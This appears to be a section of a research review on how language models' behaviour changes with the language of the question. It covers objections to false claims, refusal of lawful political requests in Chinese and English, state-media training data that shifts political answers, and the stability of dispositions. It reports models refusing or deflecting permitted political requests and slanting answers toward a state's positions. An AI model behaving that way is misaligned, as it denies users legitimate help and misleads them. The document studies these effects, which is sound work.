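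Indirect objections to a false statement often fail to change people's minds. In an experiment with 300 people, English and German speakers reliably lowered their belief in a false statement only if the answer contradicted it explicitly. Even then, they rated the statement inaccurate less than half the time. The answers averaged about 47 lines, of which usually only two or three contained an objection.

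Chinese speakers responded differently. Only answers that began with agreement and then objected indirectly had a reliable effect on them. The Chinese speakers were better educated on average, so language may not explain the difference. The researchers left out Hindi and Yoruba because the models' answers in those languages didn't always sound natural.

The researchers began each answer with "Wait a minute", in English or in the user's language, and let the model continue. This made the models object to more false statements in every language, but also to more true ones. The models evidently had more knowledge available in each language than their usual answers showed.

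### Political questions in Chinese and English

Refusal of political questions clearly varies by language. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025, repeating each question up to 100 times. In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused no more than 2.8% of the time.

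The models generally refused more in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The researchers detected refusals by looking for set phrases in short answers, including "I do not know", so the figures probably count some abstentions as refusals.

Newer Chinese models show a different pattern. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek, Doubao, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6 for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They changed only the place names, so the same request concerned China, another country or an invented place. They also compared requests for help organising people with requests for help expressing an opinion.

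| Chinese models | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Extra refusals when the request concerns China instead of another country | 62 points | about 20 points |
| Extra refusals when the request is to organise people | 27 points | 29 points |
| Answers that deflect without refusing | 2% | 23% |

A deflecting answer might send the user to official channels or give heavily qualified advice. Counting these answers as refusals widened the gap between China and other countries, but the gap remained smaller in Chinese than in English. Sensitivity to organising was stable across languages, while sensitivity to place and the manner of declining varied. The Chinese-language results are preliminary because AI reviewers scored the answers and nobody had yet settled their disagreements.

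Counting refusals alone can miss what changes between languages. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tested nine models from China and elsewhere that process images as well as text. All nine framed their answers more in line with the Chinese state's position when asked in Chinese, by 3 to 26 points, although the overall refusal rate was slightly lower in Chinese.

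Refusal rates also vary by language in Western models, and a model's country of origin doesn't always predict the language in which it refuses most. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), Claude and GPT refused questions about political figures more often in Chinese than in other languages. Two Russian models refused very often in Russian, but the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often in Arabic. In some of these refusals, the model only said that it had no information about the person.

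### Why political answers change with the language

Training data is one explanation for these differences between languages. Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found that about 3.1 million Chinese documents in an open training collection matched text from state-coordinated media. They then trained Llama 2 13B on 6,400 such documents. When asked about Chinese politics in Chinese, the trained model gave a more favourable answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. The effect spread to other languages, most strongly to those with writing systems similar to Chinese. Facts also tend to spread more between languages with similar writing systems.

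Human judges comparing commercial models' Chinese and English answers found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons. News articles in the training data explain favourable answers better than they explain refusals, because they don't contain an assistant declining to reply. Censorship could cause some refusals indirectly, by leaving a model with little Chinese text about a banned subject.

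Deliberate training is a more likely explanation for the refusals. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required developers to restrict content that threatens state power or national unity. Pan and Xu found much smaller differences between Chinese and other models on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models aren't more cautious in general. ChatGLM, which refused least of the four, came out before the rules took effect, though one model is weak evidence.

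*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) paired questions about China with similar questions about other countries, for example matching the killings at Tiananmen Square with those at Kent State University in Ohio. For 29 of 32 pairs, at least one Chinese model censored the Chinese case but not the other. General caution about state violence would not explain this difference, because it would have affected both cases.

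Chinese rules can't be the whole explanation, because American models' refusals also depend on which country a request is about. The American models that Liu and colleagues tested in English refused 22.9% of requests about China but none of the same requests about another country. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a test by Meta's Oversight Board in which ten models refused 34% of requests for political criticism about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% about freer ones. One refusal from Llama 4 Maverick included the explanation that such criticism could be illegal in China, although the test took place in Australia.

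Filters outside the model may also block an answer. Ernie Bot sometimes ended a conversation and deleted it, and Google's Gemini app refused more often than other systems because of its safety filters. Liu and colleagues counted these blocks as refusals. But two downloadable models, from Meta and Alibaba, also refused more requests about China (36.8%) than about another country (22.2%), so filters are unlikely to be the only cause. Researchers could measure how much of the language difference remains without filters by running a downloadable Chinese model in both languages on their own computers.

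### Which dispositions are most stable

Refusal of clearly harmful requests looks more like an exception than a typical disposition. No study has measured all these tendencies in the same models and languages, so any ranking is rough. For capable models in well-resourced languages, the order from most to least stable seems to be:

1. Refusing clearly harmful requests, where Mythos Preview's results hardly differed between seven languages.
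2. Saying that a problem has no solution when the prompt allows it, though the evidence covers only maths in three languages.
3. Balancing deference and caution, which varied less than warmth in Claude's conversations.
4. Contradicting a user, where the main known difference is in how directly models do it.
5. Warmth and hedging, which vary widely and partly follow the conventions of each language.
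6. Declining political requests, where both the manner and the effect of naming China change with the language.

The language of the question also determines which country's laws a model assumes by default, and this would rank near the bottom too. The top two items depend most on the model's competence in the language.
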